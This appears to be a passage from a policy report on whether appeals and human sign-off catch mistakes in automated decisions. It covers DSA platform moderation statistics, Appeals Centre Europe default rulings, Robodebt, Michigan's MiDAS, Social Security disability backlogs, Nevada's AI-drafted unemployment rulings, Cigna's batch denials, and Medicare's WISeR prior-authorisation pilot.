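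Meta's figures give some idea of how much an accuracy rate based on reversals can overstate a platform's accuracy. In early 2025, Meta's indicator of accuracy was an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later undid, which it reported as 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For the second half of the year, it reported a precision of 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram, which looks very much like the same measure subtracted from 100%. But Meta's own sampling found error rates of up to 10% on Facebook and 13% on Instagram. That threefold or fourfold gap is large, even though the two sets of figures don't cover quite the same decisions, since the first covers automated decisions in Europe and the second is global.

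TikTok's figures are also hard to compare over time. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) claimed 99.2% accuracy on 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025. The implied error rate then tripled in six months. The increase may have little to do with the software, because the 112 million removals in the second half include comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

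TikTok removed 204.5 million videos worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.95 million, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. In the fourth quarter, it removed 175.3 million and reinstated 8.36 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Over the two quarters, TikTok reinstated 4.6% of the videos it removed.

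### YouTube without its reviewers

A sudden change in a reversal rate can be informative, although the level of the rate means little. The best-known example is from March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when YouTube sent most of its reviewers home and let software remove many videos that a person would normally have checked first. YouTube knew that this would take down some harmless videos. It accepted more of those mistakes, especially in sensitive areas such as child safety and violent extremism, to avoid leaving dangerous material up.

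YouTube's video removals rose from about 6 million in the first quarter of 2020 to more than 11 million in the second. Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals they won rose from 25% to 50%. YouTube reinstated about 160,000 videos in the second quarter, roughly four times as many as in the first. In September it began to bring reviewers back.

This is strong evidence that removals became less accurate, but weaker evidence about what human reviewers contribute, because YouTube took people out of the process and let the software act on less certain cases at the same time. YouTube also mostly didn't issue "strikes", the penalties that can close a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed, which gave uploaders less reason to appeal. And it assigned extra staff to appeals, who may have found mistakes that would previously have been missed.

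Half of all appeals succeeded, but YouTube reinstated only about 1.4% of the videos it had removed. Someone monitoring only the appeal rate would have seen little sign of error.

Davy found a similar pattern at Meta in late 2024. Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. He infers that at least part of the increase in actions was over-blocking, which seems right.

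Short failures can also be hard to see in half-yearly figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025.

### Who decides the complaint, and how fast?

The DSA forbids platforms from handling complaints with software alone. Platforms publish how long complaints take from start to finish, but not how many minutes a person spends on each one.

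On Facebook and Instagram, the median time from complaint to decision in early 2025 was 0.9 hours, including any wait in a queue. Meta says it reviews every formal notice of illegal content by hand, and the median time to act on one was 9.2 hours. Notices raise legal questions and probably take longer to settle, so the gap doesn't prove that software decides the complaints. But 0.9 hours leaves little time for a queue, and the formula for waiting times implies that a human team would need a good deal of spare capacity to be this quick. It is more likely that software handles a large part of the work.

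TikTok wrote in its report for late 2023 that appeals "may be sent to moderators". This wording does not specify what happens to appeals that are not sent to them.

TikTok's moderators would have had time to read every complaint if they had done nothing else. Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, 64 more than in the previous half-year. So it had about 3,670 when it handled the 15.4 million complaints. Working 40 hours a week for 26 weeks, they could have spent 15 minutes on each complaint. The same hours spread over all 259 million actions come to 53 seconds each.

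Moderators also check videos the software can't classify, handle reports from users, and review videos that are becoming popular. If they spent a tenth of their time on appeals, each appeal would get a minute and a half. That may be enough for a short clip with an obvious answer, but not for a sarcastic political video in a language few of the moderators speak.

The trend is towards fewer human moderators. TikTok has cut its EU moderators by about 40% since October 2024, when it had 6,354. In the first half of 2026 it removed around 104 million items, 94.1% of them without human review. Meta expects its newer AI systems to need less human review in areas that are easy to automate, and says it will concentrate its experts on the most sensitive and difficult decisions. The law gives regulators little basis for objecting to these changes. *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on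 behalf of the European Commission*, a parliamentary answer from January 2025, confirms that the DSA sets no specific rules on the resources for content moderation.

The quality of a complaint also depends on what the user may add to it. EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta does not let Facebook and Instagram users effectively challenge moderation decisions. One concern was that users apparently could not explain their side or attach evidence. Without that, even a careful reviewer only looks at the same post again. The photographer can't point out that the picture is blurred in the way the rules require, so the appeal depends on the reviewer noticing it.

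### Users who complain too often

Complaints are free to send, so platforms also receive many that have no chance of success. Under Article 23 of the DSA, platforms must, after a warning, temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. This is a sensible way to protect review capacity if the platform can tell unfounded complaints from merely unwelcome ones.

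Maynard found that very large platforms reported 1.65 million suspensions of this kind in the second half of 2025, including 1.52 million by YouTube. By contrast, all the platforms together suspended 438 people for sending unfounded *notices*, in which users report other people's content.

The number of suspensions YouTube reports for frequent unfounded complaints is very hard to reconcile with the number of complaints it received. It received 7 million in those six months, which means one suspension for every four or five complaints, yet a person must complain several times to count as frequent. If each suspension concerned a different person with at least three unfounded complaints, those people sent at least about 4.6 million, or two thirds of the total. That is possible if spammers use software to contest every removal, and it would help to explain why YouTube reverses so few decisions.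 YouTube may also count suspensions in some unusual way. YouTube decides both whether a complaint is unfounded and whether to suspend the person who made it, and outsiders can't check either decision.

### Faults in the published data

These comparisons depend on data that platforms report about themselves. Platforms had to use a common machine-readable template for the second half of 2025, and the European Commission predicted in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that this would let outsiders check the reports against the database of individual decisions. Trujillo and colleagues made this check for eight social platforms and found faults at every one.

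The platforms' reports and the database often give different counts of decisions. TikTok's report has 90 million more own-initiative actions than the database does. YouTube's report lists 30 million such actions against user content, while the database has 170,000. X reported 21 million but entered none in the database. The counts for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest were much closer.

Platforms must send their statements of reasons to the database without undue delay. X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and after that its median delay was 31 days. TikTok sent none on 36 days, and its median delay was nearly 18 days. X also reported that it made practically all its decisions without automation and on the day the post appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labelled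 no database entries as fully automated. Researchers therefore can't rely on the database to find out how often a person was involved.

The accuracy figures are even harder to use. Facebook reported an overall accuracy of 100% but also reported that its software found only 52% of violating content. Both can be true after rounding if Facebook counts the huge number of harmless posts that the software correctly left alone. TikTok reported that its software found 93.8% of violating content, which is also the share of violating content on which TikTok says its software acted without human review. TikTok seems to have measured how much of the work its software did rather than how much of the violating content it found.

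Platforms were supposed to break these figures down by language, which matters because a moderation system can work well in English and badly in Maltese. Only four of the eight did, and X covered just seven of the EU's 24 official languages. In Facebook's earlier report, the share of automated actions on ordinary posts that were later undone ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English and 23.1% in Italian. All 24 languages were above the overall figure of 4.1%, which also covers Instagram and presumably includes a lot of content that has no language. Since these figures count reversals, the gap between Italian and Slovenian may just mean that Italians are more willing to complain.

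The choice of which appeals to count can greatly change the success rate. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, reports in *Appeals by Reporters* that it approved one of 153 appeals and classed 144 as invalid because they did not concern an earlier report. The success rate is 11% if the invalid appeals are excluded and under 1% if they are included. Published figures can also change later, as when Snap reissued its report as *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026).

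Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and automatic checks before publication. These would catch a wrong language code or a missing column, but not a mistaken removal.

### Winning because nobody sent the post

Out-of-court bodies are the only part of this system where outsiders routinely review individual platform decisions. They seem to find against platforms 85% of the time. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to reach this stage, or that platforms may be too lenient on their own decisions in internal review. A more mundane explanation probably accounts for most of the 85%.

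Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*. About 12,400 were within its remit and contained enough information, and the centre made 10,285 decisions. To decide a dispute properly, it needs the platform to send the disputed post. If the platform doesn't do so within 30 days, the centre may issue a *default decision* in the user's favour.

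| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user by default, without the content | 7,378 | 72% |
| For the user, after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform, after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of all cases, and 59% of those in which the centre saw the content. The 59% is much closer to the Commission's figure for out-of-court bodies in early 2025, when users won 52% of closed cases.

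In most of these cases, then, there was no independent review. Like the caseworker who can't open the tax record, the centre can't see the information it needs to check the decision.

Suspended accounts are the worst affected.

| Type of dispute | Disputes accepted | Decisions after seeing the content | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspended | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
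| Post removed | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Post left up after a report | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Meta sent the centre the disputed content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find the content, or send the user's profile description instead, which is of little use. Some of this may be due to technical difficulty, because a suspension can rest on a long history of posts. But the centre asks only for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, which a platform should be able to produce if it has just suspended the account.

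The 59% isn't an error rate either. About three quarters of the decisions behind it concern posts that a platform had left up, and roughly half of those came from three campaign groups that searched for hate speech. For removed posts alone, the centre disagreed with the platform 52% of the time. This shows that many internal reviews reach conclusions an independent reviewer would not, but it doesn't mean that half of all removals are wrong, since only the most determined users get this far.

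The campaign groups' cases can also reveal failures concentrated in one language. One group, digiQ, submitted posts in Slovak that had mostly escaped the platforms' filters or that the platforms had never assessed, and the centre agreed with it 84% of the time. Such a pattern is more useful to a regulator than a single restored photograph, which is part of why the legal scholar Evelyn Douek wants oversight to focus on the whole system of moderation.

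For the individual user, the process is slow and may change nothing. A decision took 65 days on average, by which time a post about an election or a football match has lost most of its audience. The decisions aren't binding, and a default decision contains no argument about the post that might persuade the platform to change its mind. The centre still doesn't receive consistent information about whether platforms act on its decisions. After deciding more than 1,000 of the three groups' disputes, it knew of only a handful of cases in which a platform had followed its recommendation.

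## What happened when benefits decisions outran the people who review them?

Benefits agencies rely on appeals much as platforms do, and leave it to the people affected to find many of the mistakes. Those mistakes can be harder to recover from than a lost Facebook post, because someone who loses a benefit, or gets a bill for money they have already spent, may not be able to pay the rent.

Two of the best-documented failures, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, used simple rule-based software, not machine learning. Both systems produced accusations faster than anyone checked them. The backlog in American disability benefits consists mainly of human decisions, so it is weak evidence about AI, but it shows how a shortage of reviewers affects the people waiting for one.

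### Robodebt: from 20,000 files a year to 20,000 notices a week

For years, Australia's Department of Human Services had compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch was only a reason to look further. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), an extract from a public inquiry's report, the department reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and those most likely to involve overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and asked the recipient about the discrepancy. If that didn't settle it, the officer required the employer to supply more specific payment records. The department might claim a debt only after this review.

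In 2015 the government adopted a plan to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. The department moved the process online, and from September 2016 it went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, enough to cover the same cases in 43 weeks. In the capacity inequality, V rose about fiftyfold, and the department coped by cutting L, its own time per case, to almost nothing.

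The officers had needed time to find out *when* a person had earned the money. By law, a recipient's benefit depended on actual income in each fortnight, but the tax data often gave one total for the whole year. Robodebt filled the gap by *income averaging*, dividing the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had reported.

In a simplified example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, for which she truthfully declares no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year without exact dates. The system averages this over 26 fortnights and counts her as earning A$1,000 in each, including the 13 when she earned nothing. The rules let her earn A$100 a fortnight and then reduce the benefit by 50 cents for every further dollar. Although she owes nothing, the system finds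 an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, and a 10% penalty brings the bill to A$6,435.

The employer's total and the division are both correct in this example, so a caseworker who checked only the arithmetic would have approved the debt. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff did the work but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient didn't respond. Human review would have helped only if the reviewer had also gone back to asking employers for dates.

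The department also dropped this check just as it moved on to weaker cases. Its officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files for each year, and the inquiry thought those had probably yielded most of the money. The remaining mismatches were more likely to be innocent.

### How silence became a debt

Before Robodebt, the department's officers had to establish that a debt existed. Robodebt shifted that work to recipients, who had to disprove the debt with less information than the officers and no power to compel an employer to answer. The period in question was sometimes five years earlier, although the department had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help. The department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online, and its debt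 notices didn't explain the calculation.

Many former recipients never replied to the department's letters, which went to addresses that could be years out of date. If the department heard nothing, it averaged the person's income and raised the debt. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had good reason to expect that many would not reply. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system. People who did reply could still have their income averaged, because some logged on and confirmed that the annual total was right without any warning that the department would average it.

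A Facebook user who doesn't appeal leaves an existing decision in place, but in Robodebt the failure to respond led to the decision. The people least able to contest a debt were therefore also among the most likely to get one.

Outside scrutiny didn't stop the scheme for a long time. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would not change. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, the department made the legal problem harder to identify by first supplying a 2017 opinion that supported averaging and producing the 2014 advice only when pressed.

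In December 2016 and January 2017, the media widely reported demonstrably wrong debts, families in despair and a young man's suicide. The government kept the scheme going until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the law.

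### MiDAS: fraud findings with and without an investigator

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits and to impose penalties. In many cases, nobody at the agency took part in the decision. After complaints from a member of Congress, state legislators and others, the agency reviewed the cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for fraud findings that claimants had not appealed.

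| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Reversed in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed findings | 62,784 | About 70% |

A reversal here means that the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud, but the claimant may still have owed money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat.

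Investigators may have halved the number of false accusations, but the table is not enough to establish this because the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random. Investigators may have received cases with stronger evidence, in which case fewer of their findings would have been wrong even if they had approved everything. The table also leaves out cases in which an investigator decided there was no fraud, because those cases never produced a finding.

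This uncertainty greatly affects the estimate of the investigators' catch rate. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 cases referred by the computer, 850 would be false accusations if the proportion were the same as in the computer-only group. If the investigators upheld all 150 sound accusations and 44% of the final findings were wrong, they must have upheld about 118 false accusations and rejected the other 732, a catch rate of 86%. But if only 44% of the referred accusations were false to begin with, investigators who approved every one would also end up with 44% wrong findings, and their catch rate would be zero.

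The division between computer-only cases and those with some staff involvement is somewhat uncertain. In May 2017 the agency counted roughly 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, but its final count in August was 22,589. The agency itself decided which findings to reverse. It also examined many of the computer-only cases a year before most of the others, so its standards may have changed in between.

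The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement that the agency re-examined. The agency reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the original error was spreading a worker's wages evenly over a whole quarter, so someone who worked for six weeks and then lost their job appeared to have been earning while claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

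People had handled these cases, and thousands of them still contained the same kind of error as Robodebt. If the agency had reversed nothing because of averaging, the share would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%. Some of the accused may really have been working in the disputed weeks, since the agency reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly records, which employers often didn't. The agency made another 15% of the reversals because it reached the claimant and learned something new. Australian compliance officers used to make that contact before raising a debt.

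Investigators probably prevented some false accusations. But even with an investigator on every case, an agency that kept the averaging rule would have gone on accusing innocent people.

### The claimants who didn't appeal

Claimants had appealed only 4,955 other fraud findings from this period, about 7% of the total. Even if they had won every appeal, the appeal records would have shown only about 7% of the agency's fraud findings being overturned, but re-examination overturned at least 65%.

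The imaginary housing office's 60% reversal rate greatly overstated its errors. Michigan's unappealed findings, by contrast, did worse in the review than the agency's decisions usually did on appeal, where judges reversed or modified 41% of them in the year to September 2016. That figure covers all kinds of cases, so the comparison is loose, but it is a good reason not to assume that the people who appeal are the ones with strong cases.

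The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Nearly all the people in the review would have received no refund if the agency had waited for them to appeal, because the deadlines had long passed for most of them.

### Social Security: two queues moving in opposite directions

In Australia and Michigan, agencies acted first and people had to object. An American who applies for disability benefits gets nothing until somebody decides the claim. An examiner in a state office makes the first decision. An applicant who is refused has 60 days to ask for *reconsideration*, in which a different examiner and medical team review the claim. After a second refusal, the applicant has another 60 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, as AARP explains. People make these decisions, with software that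 helps them check their drafts.

The first queue, pending initial claims, fell from 1.27 million in June 2024 to 830,000 in March 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). It then rose to 884,000 in July, according to an agency statement printed in the Cibola Citizen, and later to 911,000, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), which covers the fiscal year that ended in September. That is about 10% above the March figure but still far below the 2024 peak.

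Meanwhile, the queue for hearings grew by more than 73,000 between January 2025 and February 2026, to nearly 344,000, according to Romig and O'Connor's *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* (2026). The Social Security Administration's *Caseload Analysis Report* (2026) continues the count to the end of July.

| Month | Hearing requests received | Cases closed | Pending at end of month | Judges on duty | Pending cases per judge |
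|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 51,036 | 34,377 | 295,148 | 990 | 298 |
| January 2026 | 53,018 | 37,004 | 334,649 | 957 | 350 |
| April 2026 | 40,444 | 34,465 | 357,771 | 937 | 382 |
| July 2026 | 41,787 | 42,148 | 362,272 | 922 | 393 |

In July, for the first time that fiscal year, the judges and their staff closed more cases than they received, though only by a few hundred. The agency's budget request projected 349,000 pending hearings by the end of September and 323,000 a year later, according to Allsup's *As SSA Projects 24% Increase In Pending Disability Hearings* (2026). The queue would have had to shrink by 13,000 in two months to meet the first projection.

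The Social Security Administration describes waiting times for hearings as historically low, and its figures show a large drop, from an average of 357 days for October 2023 to April 2024 to 266 days for the same months two years later. By July 2026 the monthly average had risen back to 275 days. These averages cover only finished cases. Among pending cases, the number older than 180 days rose from about 88,000 in October to 136,000 in July. At July's pace of 1,756 closed cases per working day, the hearing offices would need about 206 working days, or roughly ten months, to clear the existing queue. A person who joined it then should probably have expected to wait longer than the published average.

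### Staff losses, faster first decisions or more appeals?

Romig and O'Connor of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research institute, say staff cuts appear to be contributing to the backlog. The agency lost 13% of its judges between January 2025 and January 2026, along with hundreds of the attorneys and paralegals who help them prepare hearings and write decisions.

Yet the total number of cases closed rose 9% in the year to July 2026, to 425,438, even though there were 11% fewer judges, according to Chronicle Legal's *ALJ Statistics Trends*. Each judge therefore closed about 22% more cases on average. Overtime made some of this possible. Staff worked 569,000 hours of it in the first ten months of the fiscal year, or more than an hour and a half per case closed. The share of decisions in the claimant's favour hardly changed (57.6%, down from 58.8%), so there is no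 sign that judges became much more lenient or harsher, but the approval rate doesn't measure whether they made more mistakes.

A rise in appeals fits the growth of the queue better. The Social Security Administration's *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2025 Actuals* lists 414,000 hearing requests and 395,000 completed hearings for fiscal 2025. In ten months of fiscal 2026, the hearing offices received 432,000 requests and closed 348,000 cases. Monthly requests rose by 25%, while monthly closures rose by about 6%. If requests had continued at the 2025 rate, about 345,000 would have arrived in those ten months, slightly fewer than the offices closed, and the queue would not have grown.

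The staff cuts still made the queue longer. The agency had about 1,100 judges in January 2025. If it had kept that many, and each had closed as many cases as the judges who stayed, they would have closed about 54,000 more in those ten months. The queue would have grown by about 30,000 instead of 84,000. This may slightly overstate the effect of the cuts, since judges with more colleagues might have worked more slowly.

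Faster first decisions explain part of the rise in appeals. In fiscal 2025, examiners completed 2.36 million initial claims, about 256,000 more than the 2.1 million that came in, and many of those additional decisions were refusals.

Hearing requests that year equalled about 18% of initial decisions. At that rate, clearing 256,000 claims from the first queue would eventually add about 45,000 requests, roughly half of the 87,000 increase. The timing also fits, since reconsideration took 241 days on average and refusals from early 2025 would have started to reach the judges that autumn. Advocator's *Social Security Hearing Updates 2026* (2026) also attributes the increase largely to cases coming out of reconsideration.

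The other half is harder to explain because these totals are compatible with any of three explanations. Examiners may have refused a larger share of claims, more of the people they refused may have appealed, or the agency may have worked faster through the 370,000 reconsiderations pending in September 2025.

Some of the first backlog has thus moved to later stages, but most of the claims that left the first queue never reached a judge. The shorter wait for a first decision is a real gain. Examiners were clearing 13% more cases a week, according to the Social Security Administration's *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026). There may also have been fewer claims to decide. *Social Security unraveling* (Savin, Freitag and Borus, 2026) reports that disability claims are falling, and people who never apply don't appear in any backlog.

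Hiring more staff would help, but it would take time. Romig and O'Connor note that a new disability examiner typically needs two years to learn to handle a large and varied workload, and that the whole agency hired fewer than 100 people in 2025.

### What the wait costs

A claimant who goes through every stage can expect to wait about 195 days for the first decision, 241 for reconsideration and 275 for a hearing. That adds up to 711 days, or nearly two years, plus the time it takes to file the two appeals. Many claimants applied because they can't work. Back pay may eventually make up some of the lost money, but it comes long after their rent is due.

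Judges awarded benefits to 204,649 people in the year to July 2026, or 48% of the cases they closed, including those they dismissed without a decision. At that rate, about 174,000 of the people waiting at the end of July would eventually be awarded benefits. Not all of them should have received benefits at the start, because people get sicker while they wait and bring new medical evidence to the hearing. But a wrong refusal has already done much of its harm by the time a judge corrects it two years later, and it still counts as a success for the appeals system in a reversal rate.

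A little over a third of applicants appeal when the agency first refuses them, so well over half of the refusals may stand without anyone looking at them again. The Social Security Administration's *Single-Year Tables Consistent With the 2026 SSI Annual Report* (2026) count refusals with no appeal pending in one of the disability programmes, but the count can't show how many were wrong. Applying the judges' approval rate to these people would be a mistake, because some of them accepted a correct decision. Others may have been too ill to continue, or may have been put off by how long an appeal takes. If a longer queue deters people from appealing, it also keeps the backlog smaller than it would otherwise be, and an agency that looks only at the number of pending cases would mistake those missing appeals for progress.

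## Does a required human signature on AI-recommended benefit denials protect applicants?

Robodebt and MiDAS could both issue accusations without anyone looking at the file. An obvious remedy is to require a person to approve every refusal. Two American programmes do this. In Nevada, a referee must approve every ruling that AI drafts in unemployment appeals. In a pilot run by Medicare, the public health insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled, a clinician must review every denial that software recommends.

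A required signature can fail to protect the applicant in several ways. The reviewer may sign without reading the file. The company that employs the reviewer may earn more from denials. The request may get stuck between two computer systems, or the decision letter may never go out, and then it makes no difference how carefully anyone read the file. At best, requiring a signature addresses only the first of these problems.

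### Nevada's referees and the five-minute draft

In Nevada, someone who disputes a decision about unemployment benefits gets a hearing before a referee, who then writes a ruling. The state's employment agency hired Google to speed up the writing. Google's tool goes through the hearing evidence and the relevant law, then drafts a ruling for the referee to approve.

The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* gives the agency's own time estimates. The tool takes five minutes to produce a draft, and a person takes another 10 to 30 minutes to check it, for a total of 15 to 35 minutes. Without AI, the process takes from 10 minutes to several hours, so the tool makes the simplest cases slower and hard ones much faster.

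The referee can do other work while the software runs, so it is fairer to count only the referee's time. But some drafts will be wrong, and the referee then has to write the ruling after all. If that happens with one draft in ten, the averages look like this (the pairing of cases with checking times is a guess):

| Time to write the ruling unaided | Time to check a draft | Average referee time with the tool |
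|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 3 hours | 30 minutes | 48 minutes |

On these assumptions, the tool saves time whenever checking takes less than 90% as long as writing. The agency would do best to use it for long cases and not for ten-minute ones. The tool doesn't shorten the hearing, which can last five hours.

In 2025 the agency's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, said referees needed three to five minutes to check the tool's output, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*. The agency later estimated 10 to 30 minutes, which seems more realistic. In tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to use all the documents. The agency's director says both faults are fixed, but a referee could hardly rule out an overlooked document in three minutes.

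Stanfield defends a short check by arguing that the referees attended the hearing and know what to look for. This gives them an advantage over the caseworkers in earlier sections, who had only a file. A referee who heard a worker explain why she quit can notice that the draft leaves the explanation out.

It is unclear whether the tool is now in use. Route Fifty described it as already working and making the process four times faster. The Nevada Independent reported in 2026 that the agency was still testing it on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks. By then the pandemic backlog, which once exceeded 40,000 appeals, had subsided, apparently without much help from the tool. Neither article reports results from live cases, so the fourfold speed-up is best treated as an estimate.

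### What a 90% success rate asks of the referee

Nevada's contract with Google requires 90% of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers, and the state wants the actual rate to be a bit higher. A tool that only just met the contract would produce 100 wrong drafts in 1,000 appeals, and only the referees could catch them before they reached claimants.

To cut the share of wrong rulings to 1%, the referees would have to correct 90 of the 100 wrong rulings and introduce no new mistakes. In the experiment with law school test questions, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors even with the most helpful explanations. Referees who did equally well would leave more than 50 wrong rulings uncorrected. They ought to do better because they have legal training and heard the evidence, but the agency should measure whether they do before relying on their review.

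We also don't know how often referees got cases wrong when they wrote every ruling themselves. If they got 8% wrong, an AI-assisted process that got 5% wrong would be an improvement.

The contract's measure of success could also become misleading. When state workers test the tool on old appeals, they can compare its draft with an earlier human decision. Once the tool is live, there is no earlier decision. If the agency counted each approval as a success, referees who stopped reading would push the success rate towards 100%. Nevada could avoid this by having a second referee decide a few appeals without seeing the draft.

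### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known example of inattentive review comes from Cigna, a private insurer. The news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software compared the treatment with the diagnosis and flagged combinations the company would not pay for. A doctor then signed the denials in batches.

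Signing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, so one doctor could have signed them all in two and a half working weeks. Spending six minutes on each would have taken 30,000 hours.

Cigna disputed the report, saying that the system handled common, low-cost procedures and that the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. That is a fair point about medical harm, but the patient could still get the bill.

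Patients brought a class action against Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, including claims about whether Cigna had honoured a promise in its insurance plans that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The ruling did not settle whether Cigna broke that promise. Several large insurers have also faced lawsuits over algorithms that sharply increased denials of care after a hospital stay, often without human oversight, as KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) notes. (KFF is a health policy research organisation.)

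Cigna's logs were enough to show that doctors weren't reading the files. The problems in Medicare's pilot are harder to detect from logs because they can arise even when a doctor reads every page.

### How a Medicare request becomes a denial

Traditional Medicare rarely requires prior authorisation, which means approval before a doctor treats a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a pilot in six states that requires it for certain services CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. The pilot is called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In each state, one technology company handles the requests. KFF counts about 207,500 people in those states who had at least one of these services in 2024.

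CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The doctor's office sends a request and medical records to the company, either directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims. The regional contractor also has to create a tracking number, which can take 24 to 36 hours.
2. The company checks that the request is complete and falls within the pilot. If not, it dismisses the request without considering whether the patient needs the treatment.
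3. The company uses software and clinicians to compare the records with Medicare's coverage rules. It should normally answer within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient.
4. If the request meets the rules, the company approves it for 120 days.
5. If the request seems not to meet them, a clinician must review it and confirm this before the company sends a denial with a detailed explanation.
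6. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

Doctors can also treat the patient first and ask for payment afterwards. The company then requests the records and decides whether Medicare should pay.

CMS wants software to approve as many requests as possible automatically, so the required human review covers only refusals. This is a sensible use of scarce clinicians for patients who need the treatment. But it doesn't catch requests that the software wrongly approves, which cost Medicare money and may expose patients to procedures they don't need.

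### What physicians changed in Texas

In Texas, about 62% of requests are approved on the first submission, rising to 84% after physician review. These figures come from Cohere Health, which handles the state's requests, by way of Washington Post Intelligence and PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

Out of 100 requests, 38 fail at first. Physicians later approve 22 of those, or 58%, and 16 remain denied. If this is the review required before every denial, it is the best evidence for the signature rule. Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds on each case, could not have reversed more than half of the software's refusals.

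But Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* describes it as a physician review "following initial non-authorization". This could mean that 38 patients in 100 were first denied, and 22 of them were approved only after their doctor sent better records or argued the case by phone. In that case, the required signature didn't prevent those 22 denials, which were reversed because the doctors persisted. The published percentages fit both readings, which have opposite implications for whether the signature protects patients.

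They also don't show how many of the 16 remaining denials are wrong. Approval rates in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, often exceed 90%, but those rates cover a much broader range of care. One would expect a higher refusal rate in a pilot that targets suspect procedures.

The other states have published even less. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records and released roughly the first thousand pages in September (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). The records show that two companies alone denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. EFF found that Virtix Health, which handles Washington State, denied more requests than it approved.

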